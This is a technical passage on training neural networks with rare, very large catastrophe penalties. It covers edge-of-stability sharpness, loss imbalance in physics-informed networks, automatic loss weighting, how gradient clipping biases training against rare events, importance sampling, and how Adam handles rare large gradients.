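The quadratic example has the same curvature everywhere, while a neural network's curvature changes as it trains. Cohen and colleagues found that the largest curvature, called the sharpness, usually grows until it reaches the stability limit. They trained on the whole dataset at every step to remove the noise of mini-batches. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009.

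At ordinary learning rates α, the sharpness climbs to about 2/α and stays there. In a run with α = 0.01, the parameters began to oscillate along the steepest direction once the sharpness passed the limit of 200, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. The loss then resumed falling, with many small rises, whereas a quadratic loss would have diverged. When the researchers lowered the learning rate mid-run, raising the limit from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately started to climb again. Training can avoid the limit altogether, but in one comparison this took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

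Cohen and colleagues could not explain why the sharpness rises. Later theory has made more progress on what happens at the limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and proved that, within a large region, training ends with a sharpness just below 2/α. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) applies bifurcation theory, the study of abrupt changes in a system's long-run behaviour. With mini-batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at one value, although the learning rate and batch size still influence it.

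So when a loss has a dominant term, training probably has little room below the stability limit to begin with. A network already at the limit can recover from a small excess because its sharpness falls again. The penalty (w/2)y² has curvature w at every parameter value, so it can't recover this way.

### Measured imbalance in physics-informed networks

Physics-informed neural networks are trained to satisfy an equation and its boundary conditions, with a loss term for each. Wang, Teng and Perdikaris (2020), in *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in physics-informed neural networks*, recorded each term's gradients separately. On the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves, the boundary term's gradients clustered near zero while the equation term's were far larger. The equation term dominated training, so the network learned a function that roughly satisfied the equation but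 got the boundary wrong. That function was of little use, because an equation without boundary conditions can have infinitely many solutions.

The researchers traced the imbalance in a simpler equation whose solution is sin(Cx). The equation contains a second derivative, which multiplies the solution's amplitude by C². Their bound on the equation term's gradient grows like C⁴, while the bound for the boundary term doesn't depend on C. At C = 10, the bounds differ by a factor of around ten thousand. These are upper bounds, so the actual gradients may not differ this much, but the gap between them did widen in simulations as C increased.

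The loss terms also differed in curvature. On the Helmholtz problem, the equation term's curvature reached 100,000, which would limit plain gradient descent to a learning rate of 0.00002. During training, the equation loss oscillated wildly while the boundary loss tended to fall.

Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. One sets the weight of the boundary term automatically, aiming for

target weight = largest gradient entry of the equation term / average gradient entry of the boundary term

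with all entries taken as absolute values. Each update moves the actual weight 90% of the way to this target. The other remedy is a new network architecture, which leaves the weights alone but cuts the largest curvature to about a third. The errors below are relative to the exact solution. The Klein–Gordon equation is another wave equation.

| Method | Helmholtz, range over nine network sizes | Klein–Gordon, one network |
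|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.1–31% | 17.9% |
| Automatic weight | 0.45–5.4% | 1.1% |
| New architecture | 0.94–5.3% | 2.0% |
| Both | 0.15–1.1% | 0.28% |

The architecture helped almost as much as the weighting, so unequal weights were only part of the trouble. On a third problem, the flow of a fluid in a box with a moving lid, all four versions failed. It helped to have the network predict a different quantity, one that always yields a velocity field that conserves fluid, so the loss no longer needed a term for conservation.

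Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Gradient Pathology in PINNs through Aligned Constraint* that the gradients of the equation and the boundary conditions oppose each other and trap the network in local minima. They argue that adaptive weighting doesn't fundamentally resolve this, and they reformulate the loss terms to reduce the conflict. A positive weight changes a gradient's length but not its direction, so if two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, no choice of positive weights gives a small step that reduces both losses.

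### How automatic weighting works

The simplest scheme divides each term by its own size. *Multi Task Denoiser Training for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) weights each task by the inverse of its loss in an earlier training run, because tasks with small losses otherwise stopped contributing early. But the size of a loss can be a poor guide to the size of its gradient. In an exploratory version of their drug-discovery model, Nigam and colleagues found that one laboratory stage made up 82.2% of the total loss but only 14.5% of the summed gradient lengths in the shared layers. Weighting by inverse loss cut that stage's share of the loss to 33.8%, which, all else being equal, would also have reduced its already small share of the gradient.

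Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, let the model learn the weights. They treat each task's errors as random noise of unknown size σ, which for two tasks leads to the loss

L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/(2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

Training adjusts each σ along with the model's parameters. A larger σ lowers the weight of its task, and the log σ term stops σ from growing forever. In practice the program trains s = log σ², which avoids division by zero. Under plain gradient descent, the update for each task is

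s_new = s + (α/2)(e^(−s)L − 1)

so s rises while the weighted loss e^(−s)L is above 1 and falls while it is below 1. In a test that combined depth estimation with labelling the objects in street scenes, the learned weights gave a depth error of 0.533 pixels, against 0.573 for the best fixed pair of weights that the researchers tried.

GradNorm works on gradients instead. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, update the weights at each training step as follows:

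1. For each task i, measure G_i, the length of the gradient of w_i L_i in the last layer that all the tasks share.
2. Compute r_i, the fraction of the task's initial loss that remains, divided by the average of this fraction over all tasks. A slow learner has an r_i above 1.
3. Set a target for G_i, equal to the average gradient length times r_i^a. The designer chooses the exponent a, and a = 0 asks for equal lengths.
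4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent on the sum of |G_i − target|, holding the targets fixed.
5. Rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks.

In a synthetic test, two tasks of the same form had outputs of scale 1 and 100. With equal weights, the large task stopped the model from learning the small one. GradNorm raised the small task's weight and reduced the combined error, with each task's error measured against its own starting loss. It also did better than uncertainty weighting, whose weights grew too fast as the losses fell, which effectively raised the learning rate.

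### Do fixed weights do as well?

The gains on real data were smaller. On a set of indoor photographs, GradNorm lowered the depth error from 0.944 metres with equal weights to 0.925 metres. Chen and colleagues also trained a network with fixed weights derived from GradNorm. Its depth error was 0.939 metres, but it did slightly better than GradNorm on the other two tasks. So much of the benefit may come from finding good weights, and less from changing them during training.

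Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested this by training translation models on pairs of languages. They varied the fixed weights to trace a curve of the best trade-offs between the two languages, and found that GradNorm and four other specialised methods reached points on that curve but none beyond it. In most runs the automatic weights hardly changed. Searching over a coarse grid of learning rates changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed, so earlier papers may have reported gains because their baselines were poorly tuned.

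Even untuned weights can be competitive. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested giving every task a weight of 1 and adding ordinary regularization. None of the specialised methods it tested consistently beat this on three image datasets or on simulated robot tasks, and one took about 35 times as long per pass through the data. Another, which sets its weights without an upper bound, crashed from numerical overflow in every robot run. But the robot experiments normalised the rewards first, so the equal weights applied to rewards already on a similar scale. In the street-scene data, the losses differed by a factor of about 10.

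*Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025), a newer comparison, found more benefit from the specialised methods. The researchers tuned 16 methods, including equal weights, on a task that combined recognising one digit with redrawing another, and most beat equal weights. With two similar tasks, the advantage disappeared because the automatic weights settled near one half each. On street scenes, it appeared only after the researchers added a third task, and it grew with the number of object classes. Uncertainty weighting was not among the eight methods they judged promising enough to test further, and fixed weights could still compete with the other methods.

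The practical problem with fixed weights is finding them, since a grid search becomes infeasible with many tasks. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the best weights stay fairly consistent across model sizes, which suggests searching with a small model first. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) found that good fixed weights tend to give the tasks gradients of similar size, and uses this to choose weights without a computationally intensive search.

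### What equal gradients erase

Similar gradients are a sensible aim when the tasks matter equally, and the benchmarks mostly assume they do. Xin and colleagues show that the ranking of methods can depend on this assumption. One specialised method ranked above GradNorm when French counted for 90% of the score, but below it when French and Chinese counted equally.

If a designer multiplies a loss by a million because the outcome is a million times worse, automatic weighting removes the factor. For uncertainty weighting this follows from the formula. With L held fixed, the best σ² is L itself, and the gradient that reaches the model is then that of L divided by 2L, which is the gradient of ½ log L. Since

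log(1,000,000 × L) = log L + log 1,000,000

the penalty factor has become an added constant, which has no gradient. GradNorm cancels it too. If two terms would otherwise have equal gradients and one carries a factor of a million, then at a = 0 the weights settle at about 1.999998 for the ordinary term and 0.000002 for the catastrophe.

In the one-parameter model with a penalty strength of two million, ordinary batches contributed an average push of +1 and the catastrophe contributed −2, leaving a net push away from the shortcut. If the two averages are weighted to be equal in size, they cancel, and training no longer pushes the parameter away from the shortcut. They would still cancel if the penalty strength were two billion.

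A rare term also disrupts the weighting rules. On a batch without a catastrophe, the catastrophe term's gradient is zero. If it replaced the boundary term in Wang and colleagues' formula, the target weight would be infinite and the weighted gradient NaN. Uncertainty weighting can instead drive the weight to zero. Suppose a catastrophe with a loss of a million occurs while s is 0 and the learning rate is 0.001. Under plain gradient descent, s jumps to about 500, and the weight e^(−500) underflows to zero in float32. After that, s can fall by at most 0.0005 per step, so the weight takes about a million steps to return to its original value.

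Even a catastrophe loss that stays high throughout training can end up with less weight. *AW-EL-PINNs* (2025), which applies uncertainty weighting to optimal control problems, describes this as "de-prioritizing poorly performing tasks" so that the other tasks can learn. GradNorm with *a* > 0 instead gives larger gradients to tasks that learn slowly, but it measures progress relative to each task's own starting loss, so it treats a catastrophe like any other slow task.

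A designer can keep the priority by separating it from the units. The program first divides each term by its natural scale, measured without the penalty factor, then multiplies the catastrophe term by a fixed factor. But this factor only sets a trade-off. As Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) stress in *Position*, a penalty weight doesn't specify what level of the penalised quantity is acceptable. In their example, searching for the weight that would leave half of a network's parameters at zero took seven complete training runs. The fixed factor also brings back the original difficulty, because a priority of a million again gives a condition number of a million in the two-parameter example.

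## Gradient clipping and the rare, very large loss

A large penalty on a rare catastrophe also creates a sampling problem. The penalty affects training only when a batch contains a catastrophe, and raising the penalty doesn't make such batches more common.

### Why a larger penalty doesn't make a rare event easier to find

Suppose an example has a loss of C with probability p and a loss of zero otherwise. The average loss is pC and the average squared loss is pC², so the variance is

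pC² − (pC)² = p(1 − p)C²

Averaging over a batch of n independent examples divides the variance by n. The standard error of the batch's estimate is therefore C√(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by the true average, pC, gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(np))

The size of the error relative to the average loss doesn't depend on the penalty C, because multiplying C by 1,000 multiplies both by 1,000. The same is true of the gradient, as long as the catastrophe's gradient is proportional to C.

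With p = 10^−6, the estimate from a batch of 1,000 examples has a relative error of about 3,200%. 99.9% of such batches contain no catastrophe, so the estimate is zero. Nearly all the others contain exactly one, which makes the estimate 1,000 times too high. Reducing the relative error to 100% takes a million examples, and reducing it to 10% takes 100 million.

The penalty's size affects the direction of the average gradient and the length of the steps on batches that contain a catastrophic outcome. Engineers usually shorten very long steps by clipping the gradient.

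### Clipping by value, by norm and by recent history

Clipping by value limits each entry of the gradient separately to the range from −c to c:

clipped g_i = max(−c, min(c, g_i))

Clipping by norm shrinks the whole gradient if its length ‖g‖ exceeds c:

clipped g = min(1, c/‖g‖) × g

Suppose a batch has the gradient (1,000,000, 1), where the first entry comes from a catastrophe penalty and the second from the everyday task. With a clipping threshold of c = 1, clipping by value gives (1, 1), which points in a different direction. Clipping by norm keeps the direction but gives about (1, 0.000001), which leaves almost no gradient for the everyday task. If the first entry were infinite, clipping by value would still return 1 for it, while clipping by norm would multiply infinity by zero and return NaN.

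A fixed threshold can become too loose as training progresses. Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *ZClip*, give the example of gradients that typically have a length of 0.8 early on and 0.2 later. With c = 1, a late gradient of 0.9 passes unclipped although it is far above normal. Their method keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of recent gradient lengths and computes

z = (‖g‖ − μ)/σ

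If z is above 2.5, ZClip shortens the gradient to a length of μ + (2.5²/z)σ. In a test at a high learning rate, a billion-parameter language model diverged early both without clipping and with a fixed threshold of 1, but trained stably with ZClip.

Because z is in the denominator, ZClip cuts extreme gradients to a shorter length than moderate ones. If μ is 1 and σ is 0.1, a gradient of length 1.5 becomes 1.125, while a gradient of length one million becomes 1.00000006. Kumar and colleagues reason that a very long gradient generally indicates noise. That is plausible for ordinary text, but with a catastrophe penalty the longest gradients are the ones that carry information about the catastrophe.

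*AdaGC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each tensor its own threshold, a few percent above the running average of its past clipped gradient lengths, so a spike in one layer doesn't shrink the gradients of the others. AdaGC removed all loss spikes in three language models and raised their accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5% compared with a single global threshold. Its thresholds adapt slowly by design. With a limit of 1.05 times the average and a smoothing factor of 0.98, a threshold can rise by only 0.1% per step, so doubling would take about 700 steps even if every batch contained a catastrophe.

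### Why clipping speeds up training

The learning rate of plain gradient descent has to stay below 2 divided by the curvature. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, estimated the curvature at different points in the training of a language model and found that it was strongly correlated with the length of the gradient. They therefore assume that

curvature ≤ L₀ + L₁‖g‖

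for some constants L₀ and L₁. When the gradient is very long, the limit on the learning rate is roughly 2/(L₁‖g‖). A step at that limit has a length of about 2/L₁, however long the gradient is. Safe steps thus have a maximum length, and clipping by norm enforces one.

Without clipping, a fixed learning rate has to be small enough for the steepest point training might reach, so it is needlessly small everywhere else. Zhang and colleagues prove bounds on the number of steps needed with and without clipping. Suppose L₀ and L₁ are both 1, the loss starts 1 above its minimum, and the goal is a gradient of length 0.1. Clipped gradient descent needs at most 2,020 steps. If gradients can be as long as one million, gradient descent with a fixed learning rate and no clipping needs at least about 790,000 steps on the hardest loss of this kind.

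Those figures assume exact gradients. For mini-batches, Zhang and colleagues assume that no batch's gradient differs from the true one by more than a fixed bound, and the number of steps in their guarantee grows with that bound. A catastrophe with a gradient of one million makes the bound about one million. *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex (L₀,L₁)-Smooth Functions* (2025) allows unbounded noise, but only if extreme values are very unlikely. For convex losses, it shows that L₁ then adds a term to the number of steps instead of multiplying it.

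Clipping can also help when the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme gradients are common enough for the variance to be infinite. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) may fail under these conditions, while clipped SGD converges with high probability, according to the summary in *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026). Many of the earlier proofs concern the average of the parameters over the whole run. *On the Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped Gradient Methods* (Liu, 2026) proves optimal convergence rates for the final parameters, which are what people normally use.

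Clipping mainly improves reliability. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues, 2026) compares bounds on the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy with a failure probability of at most δ. If the noise is known only to have a finite variance, the bound without clipping grows in proportion to 1/δ, while the bound with a well-chosen clipping threshold grows with log(4/δ). Reducing the failure probability from 1% to one in a million multiplies the unclipped bound by 10,000 and the clipped bound by at most about 2.5. If the noise has somewhat lighter tails, clipping improves only a minor term in the bound, which becomes negligible as the required accuracy increases.

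*Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (He, 2025) points out that SGD can also handle heavy tails without clipping, achieving comparable bounds on convex problems if it keeps the parameters within a fixed region. The paper makes a stronger case for clipping when the extreme values are nearly symmetric, because clipped methods then converge even if the noise is so extreme that it has no finite mean.

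All of these guarantees depend on how the designer chooses the threshold. For noise with finite variance and a run of N steps, Suvorikova and colleagues use a threshold proportional to

√(average of ‖g‖²) × √(N/log(4/δ))

If a catastrophe has a gradient of C and a probability of p, the threshold is about C√(pN/log(4/δ)), ignoring the constant factor. With δ = 1%, the threshold exceeds C once the run is long enough to contain about six catastrophes, so longer runs would not clip them. In practice, programs often use the same fixed threshold for runs of any length.

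### How clipping reverses the one-parameter example

In the one-parameter model, ordinary batches push x towards the risky shortcut with strength 1, and a fraction p of batches push it away with strength C. With p = 10^−3 and C = 10^6, the average push towards the shortcut is

0.999 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ −999

so training should move strongly away from it. Clipping every batch at 1 leaves the ordinary gradients unchanged but reduces the catastrophe's gradient from a million to 1. The average becomes

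0.999 − 0.001 × 1 = 0.998

Training now moves towards the shortcut almost as fast as if there were no penalty.

For any threshold c between 1 and C, the average push is (1 − p) − pc, the same as a penalty strength of c would give. Raising C from a million to a billion therefore has no effect. The average push has the right sign only if c exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is 999 here and about a million if p = 10^−6. A threshold below 1 makes all gradients equally long, so training moves in the direction of most batches' gradients.

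Lowering the learning rate doesn't fix the error that clipping causes. Without clipping, x swings widely at a learning rate of 0.001 but stays close to the correct value of −1 at 10^−6. With clipping at 1, x ends up near 1 at either learning rate.

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, studied this bias in general. One of their examples has a loss of (x + a)²/2 with probability p and x²/2 otherwise. The average loss is lowest at x = −pa. If the threshold is small enough to clip only the rare gradient, clipped SGD settles where

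(1 − p)x + pc = 0

With a = 10^6, p = 10^−3 and c = 1, the true minimum is at −1,000, but clipped SGD stops at about −0.001.

They prove that if the noise has variance σ², clipped SGD is guaranteed to reduce the length of the true gradient only to the order of

min(σ, σ²/c)

Lowering the learning rate or training longer does not improve this. The bound is tight, because for any threshold there is a loss on which clipped SGD gets stuck at a gradient of about that length. In the paper's experiment with skewed noise, lowering the learning rate let unclipped SGD reach smaller gradients but did not help clipped SGD.

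Setting the threshold from the data doesn't remove the bias either. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) analyses a method that clips at a chosen quantile of the gradient lengths. If the loss has the same two outcomes and the rare one has probability ω, clipping at the 1 − ω quantile can make training settle at the minimum of the common outcome's loss. The bias can persist even when the threshold is the median.

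### When the bias is harmless

Clipping changes the average gradient by no more than the average amount by which gradients exceed the threshold:

bias ≤ average of max(‖g‖ − c, 0)

In the one-parameter example, the bias is 0.001 × 999,999, or about 1,000, which is the difference between the average gradient without clipping (−999) and with it (+0.998). If the rare gradients had a length of 1.1 instead of a million, the bias would be at most 0.0001. So a threshold that few batches exceed is harmless only if those batches don't exceed it by much. The fraction of clipped batches is easy to log, but it would be 0.1% in both cases, so it doesn't show how large the bias is.

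The bias also disappears if the noise is symmetric, because clipping then removes equal amounts on both sides. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) proposes symmetry as an explanation for why clipping works in practice. The gradients of its image classifiers appeared roughly symmetric, and a threshold of about 1 worked well. A catastrophe penalty is asymmetric by design, since there is no equally large reward to balance it.

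Clipping can do harm even when the noise is symmetric. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, for a simple quadratic loss with Gaussian noise, clipping at any fixed threshold makes the average of the parameters over a long run less precise.

If the noise has a known maximum, a high enough threshold is also safe. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) proves that the average clipped gradient then still points downhill. But in the example the largest deviation is about C, so a threshold chosen this way would be of the same order as the penalty and do little to shorten the steps.

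Clipping introduces no bias when it is applied to the gradient over all the data, because it changes only the gradient's length. In the example, a full gradient that pushes away from the shortcut with strength 999 would still push away from it after clipping, but with strength 1.

The harm may not show up in a short run. Suvorikova and colleagues trained a model to predict clicks on items shown at random, using 12.4 million records from a system that favoured some items. To correct for this, they gave more weight to items the system had rarely shown. The largest weight was 12,500. They chose a clipping threshold on separate validation runs and kept it fixed. The table compares the 95th percentile, over repeated runs, of the error relative to the best possible model.

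| Length of run | Error with clipping, as a multiple of the error without |
|---|---|
| Length used to choose the threshold | 0.63 |
| 4.2 million steps | 0.79 |
| 33.6 million steps | 1.89 |

Early in training, clipping helps by reducing gradient noise. Over a longer run the noise averages out but the bias from clipping doesn't, so a designer who tunes the threshold on short runs could choose one that harms the final model.

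Clipping can also disadvantage small groups in the data. Koloskova and colleagues cite experiments on private training, which clips gradients to limit what a model reveals about individuals. In those experiments, classes with few examples had larger gradients, so clipping affected those classes more.

### Larger batches

Averaging more examples before clipping brings the result closer to that of the full gradient. Suppose the program averages 1,000 of the example's batches and then clips at 1. A large batch without a catastrophe, which has a probability of 37%, still pushes towards the shortcut with strength 1. Any other pushes away with strength 1, so the average push is

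0.368 − 0.632 ≈ −0.26

which has the right sign. The sign changes when more than half of the large batches contain a catastrophe, which takes about 0.69/p of the original batches. That is 693 here but about 693,000 if p is one in a million.

Lobanov and Koloskova (2026), in *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness*, prove that for models large enough to fit every training example, clipping does not stop training from converging if the batch size is at least 72(ρ − 1). Here ρ is an upper limit on the ratio of the average squared length of single-example gradients to the squared length of the true gradient. For the example's gradients, ρ is about 1,000, which gives a batch size of about 72,000. This is far more than the 693 that are enough here, because the theorem covers many possible losses. If the model cannot fit every example, an error of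 the order of σ/√B + σ²/(cB) remains, which shrinks as the batch size B grows.

The program has to average the gradients before it clips. Private training instead clips each example's gradient before averaging, and *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) explores this order for training in general. In the one-parameter model, clipping each gradient at 1 before averaging leaves an average push of 0.998 at any batch size.

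When the program clips by norm, larger batches can also slow learning on the everyday task. In the example, 63% of the large batches contain a catastrophe, which gives the batch's average gradient a norm of about 1,000 or more. Clipping that norm to 1 shrinks the ordinary examples' share of the gradient by the same factor, so the model learns little about the everyday task from those batches.

Another option is error feedback, which in its simplest form stores what clipping removes and adds it to the next gradient. Lobanov and Koloskova mention work that combines it with momentum. In the one-parameter model, a single catastrophe would leave a remainder of 999,999, which training would apply in steps of strength 1 over about 500,000 batches. This preserves the full penalty, but the stored gradient becomes outdated and would keep moving the parameter away from the shortcut long after the model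 had stopped taking it.

### Sampling catastrophes more often

Importance sampling draws rare cases more often and corrects for this with weights. If a case has probability p in reality and q in training, its weight is p/q. On average, the weighted gradient is the same as it would be without importance sampling.

Suppose the designer arranges for half of the batches in the example to contain a catastrophe. A catastrophe gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so its gradient falls from a million to 2,000. An ordinary batch gets a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The average push is

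0.5 × 1.998 − 0.5 × 2,000 ≈ −999

exactly as before. The relative error of the catastrophe term is now √((1 − q)/(nq)), which for 100 batches is 10% instead of 316%.

Importance sampling also lowers the threshold needed to preserve the sign from 999 to about 2. The program has to apply the weights before clipping, because clipping first would cut the catastrophe's gradient to c and the weight would then shrink it further. The table shows the average push towards the shortcut for each method.

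| Clipping threshold | One batch at a time | Average of 1,000 batches | Half catastrophes, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.998 | −0.26 | 0 |
| 10 | +0.989 | −6.0 | −4.0 |
| 100 | +0.899 | −63 | −49 |
| 10,000 | −9.0 | −999 | −999 |
| None | −999 | −999 | −999 |

*FIRE* (2022) uses importance sampling in reinforcement learning for services that run on servers close to their users. If simulated servers fail only at their natural rate, the program may learn that backups aren't worth the storage they use. The method therefore simulates failures more often and corrects the updates for the higher failure rate.

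Most research on importance sampling of rare failures aims to measure how often the failures happen rather than to train on them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) estimates an agent's failure probability by choosing starting conditions that are more likely to lead to failure and weighting the results. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to long sequences of decisions by learning which disturbances to sample more often in each state. The same methods could supply dangerous cases for training.

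To use importance sampling, the designer needs to know which cases to favour, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that learning this requires many examples of failure. Importance sampling can also make the problem worse if it overlooks one kind of failure. Suppose one kind of crash has a probability of one in 10,000 in reality but only one in 10 million in the simulator. The crash then appears less often than before, and its weight of 1,000 makes its gradient 1,000 times larger when it does appear. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce rare failures, warns that such weights can make the estimate collapse even though the program samples more failures overall.

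Leaving out the weights would avoid these extremes, but it would train the model as if catastrophes were far more common than they are. With a penalty strength of only 10, the true average push in the example is 0.989 towards the shortcut, whereas without weights it would be 4.5 away from it.

### Separate clipping for each loss term

A program can also clip the everyday gradient and the catastrophe gradient separately before adding them:

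step direction = −[clip(g_task, c₁) + clip(g_catastrophe, c₂)]

With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 1,000, the gradient (1,000,000, 1) from earlier becomes (1,000, 1), so the everyday task keeps its full gradient. This usually requires a separate backpropagation for each term, because the program can't separate the two gradients once it has added them.

Separate clipping alone doesn't prevent the reversal. If c₂ is 1 and catastrophes appear in one batch in a thousand, the average push is still 0.998 towards the shortcut. The rarer catastrophes are in training, the higher the designer has to set c₂, and importance sampling makes this much easier. If it puts a catastrophe in half of the batches, c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 20 give an average push of about −9, away from the shortcut, and no catastrophe's gradient is more than about 10 times as long as an ordinary one.

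These thresholds keep the model away from the shortcut, but they don't preserve differences in severity. After weighting, catastrophes with penalty strengths of 100,000 and a million have gradients of 200 and 2,000, and clipping reduces both to 20. To make the model treat the second as ten times worse, a designer needs a separate threshold for each, in proportion to the penalties.

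## How adaptive optimisers respond to rare, very large gradients

Adam (adaptive moment estimation) is the most widely used of the adaptive optimisers, which give each parameter its own step size. Developers trained GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 with Adam or its close variant AdamW, which also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Adam works well when the loss is large on every batch, but poorly when a large gradient is rare, because it divides out most of that gradient's size and soon returns to full-sized steps on ordinary batches.

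### Adam's update, line by line

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. If g_t is the gradient at step t, the averages are

m_t = β₁m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂)g_t²

Both start at zero, so their early values are too small. Adam corrects for this by dividing:

m̂_t = m_t/(1 − β₁^t)

v̂_t = v_t/(1 − β₂^t)

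It then updates the parameter:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − αm̂_t/(√v̂_t + ε)

The usual averaging constants are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m mostly reflects the last 10 or so steps and v the last 1,000 or so. The small constant ε, usually 10^−8, prevents division by zero.

If the gradient g stays the same for a long time, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals |g|, so the parameter moves by α per step, whatever the gradient's size. *SoftSignSGD(S3)* (Peng, Qin et al., 2025) therefore describes Adam as a sign-like optimiser, one that mostly uses the direction of each parameter's gradient. The paper credits this for Adam's success on transformers, whose gradients differ greatly in size between layers.

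Steps can exceed α when the gradient changes. For β₁² < β₂, Peng and colleagues show that late in training the largest possible step, in multiples of α, is

(1 − β₁)/(√(1 − β₂) × √(1 − β₁²/β₂))

which is about 7.27 at the usual settings. To approach it, the gradient has to keep its sign and grow by about 11% per step. A single spike after a quiet period gives a first step of 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2.

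### A common factor cancels, but a ratio does not

Multiplying the whole loss by 1,000 makes both m and √v 1,000 times larger, so the step stays the same apart from the effect of ε. For gradients near 1, that effect is about one part in 100 million. It matters only for very small gradients, such as a steady gradient of 10^−8, which gives half the normal step.

The number format still limits how large a gradient the optimiser can handle. A float32 gradient of 10^22 is finite, but its square overflows, so v becomes infinite and stays infinite. Every step for that parameter is then zero for the rest of training. An infinite gradient makes both averages infinite and the step NaN.

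Adam also removes some differences in scale between loss terms. In the two-parameter loss x²/2 + (w/2)y², the gradient with respect to y has a constant factor w, which Adam cancels. If x and y start at the same value, they follow almost the same path even at w = 10^6, where plain gradient descent needs millions of steps. But this works only because each term has its own parameter. If the everyday loss were (x − y)²/2 and the penalty (w/2)(x + y)², both parameters would have the same curvature, and rescaling them separately would leave the condition number at w.

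When two loss terms share a parameter, Adam receives only the sum of their gradients. If every batch contributes a gradient of −1 from the everyday task and +1,000,000 from a penalty, the parameter moves in the direction that reduces the penalty, and the everyday task has almost no influence on it. If the penalty appears in only a few batches, the outcome depends on how long v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, stays large after each one.

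### The counterexample of one large gradient in three

Reddi, Kale and Kumar's best-known counterexample has a single parameter x between −1 and 1. The gradient is C on every third step and −1 on the other two, with C > 2. The three gradients add up to C − 2, which is positive, so the best value is x = −1. Reddi and colleagues prove that Adam converges to x = 1, the worst value, when β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²).

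With C = 3, for example, β₂ is 0.1, so v almost entirely reflects the latest gradient. Once the averages settle into a cycle, Adam takes one step of about 1.05α towards −1, followed by steps of 0.76α and 0.97α towards 1. It therefore moves 0.68α in the wrong direction every three steps. Plain gradient descent would move a net α in the right direction, with one step of 3α towards −1 and two steps of α towards 1.

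Such a small β₂ is unusual, but Reddi and colleagues also prove that for any constants with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the usual settings, Adam fails on some problem. In their proof, the large gradient becomes rarer and larger as the averages get longer. A larger ε doesn't rule out failure, because they construct another counterexample for any fixed ε.

*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) shows that the three-step pattern makes Adam fail for every choice of β₁ and β₂ below 1. The large gradient only has to be 2 + δ for a sufficiently small δ. The result also holds for AdamW and several other variants, and Adam also fails on a version of the pattern with random order.

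How small δ must be for Adam to fail depends on the settings. With the usual values, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the formulas give a limit of about 0.00005, so Adam fails on this pattern only if the large gradient is between 2 and about 2.00005. The two directions are then almost equally good, and choosing the wrong one increases the loss very little. With gradients of 3, −1 and −1, Adam works at the usual settings, because v hardly changes over three steps and Adam behaves much like ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

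Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, object that Reddi and colleagues choose the problem after fixing β₁ and β₂, whereas engineers start with a problem and then tune β₁ and β₂. They prove that, for a fixed problem, Adam converges if β₁ < √β₂ and β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the problem. If no single set of parameters is best for every batch, the proof guarantees only that Adam converges to a neighbourhood of a point where the average gradient is zero.

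One study trained models on two standard image datasets with 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂. When β₂ was large, the error was low for almost every β₁. In one region where both constants were small, the error was about 1.4 times higher.

The threshold for β₂ rises with the number of batches in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues also describe a region of settings below the threshold where Adam diverges to infinity, and this region expands to cover all settings as the number of batches grows. Heilman and Mohanty question whether the divergence proof covers every setting claimed, but they expect the gaps to be fixable. They also cite a 2025 theorem that, on a class of quadratic problems, Adam converges to the true minimum if and only if the data distribution is symmetric, and a catastrophe penalty breaks this symmetry.

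### How long the effect of a catastrophe lasts

Suppose that in the one-parameter model, a catastrophe with a gradient of C = 10^6 occurs every 100,000 steps, while ordinary batches keep their gradient of −1. The average push towards the shortcut is

0.99999 − 0.00001 × 1,000,000 ≈ −9

so training should move away from the shortcut.

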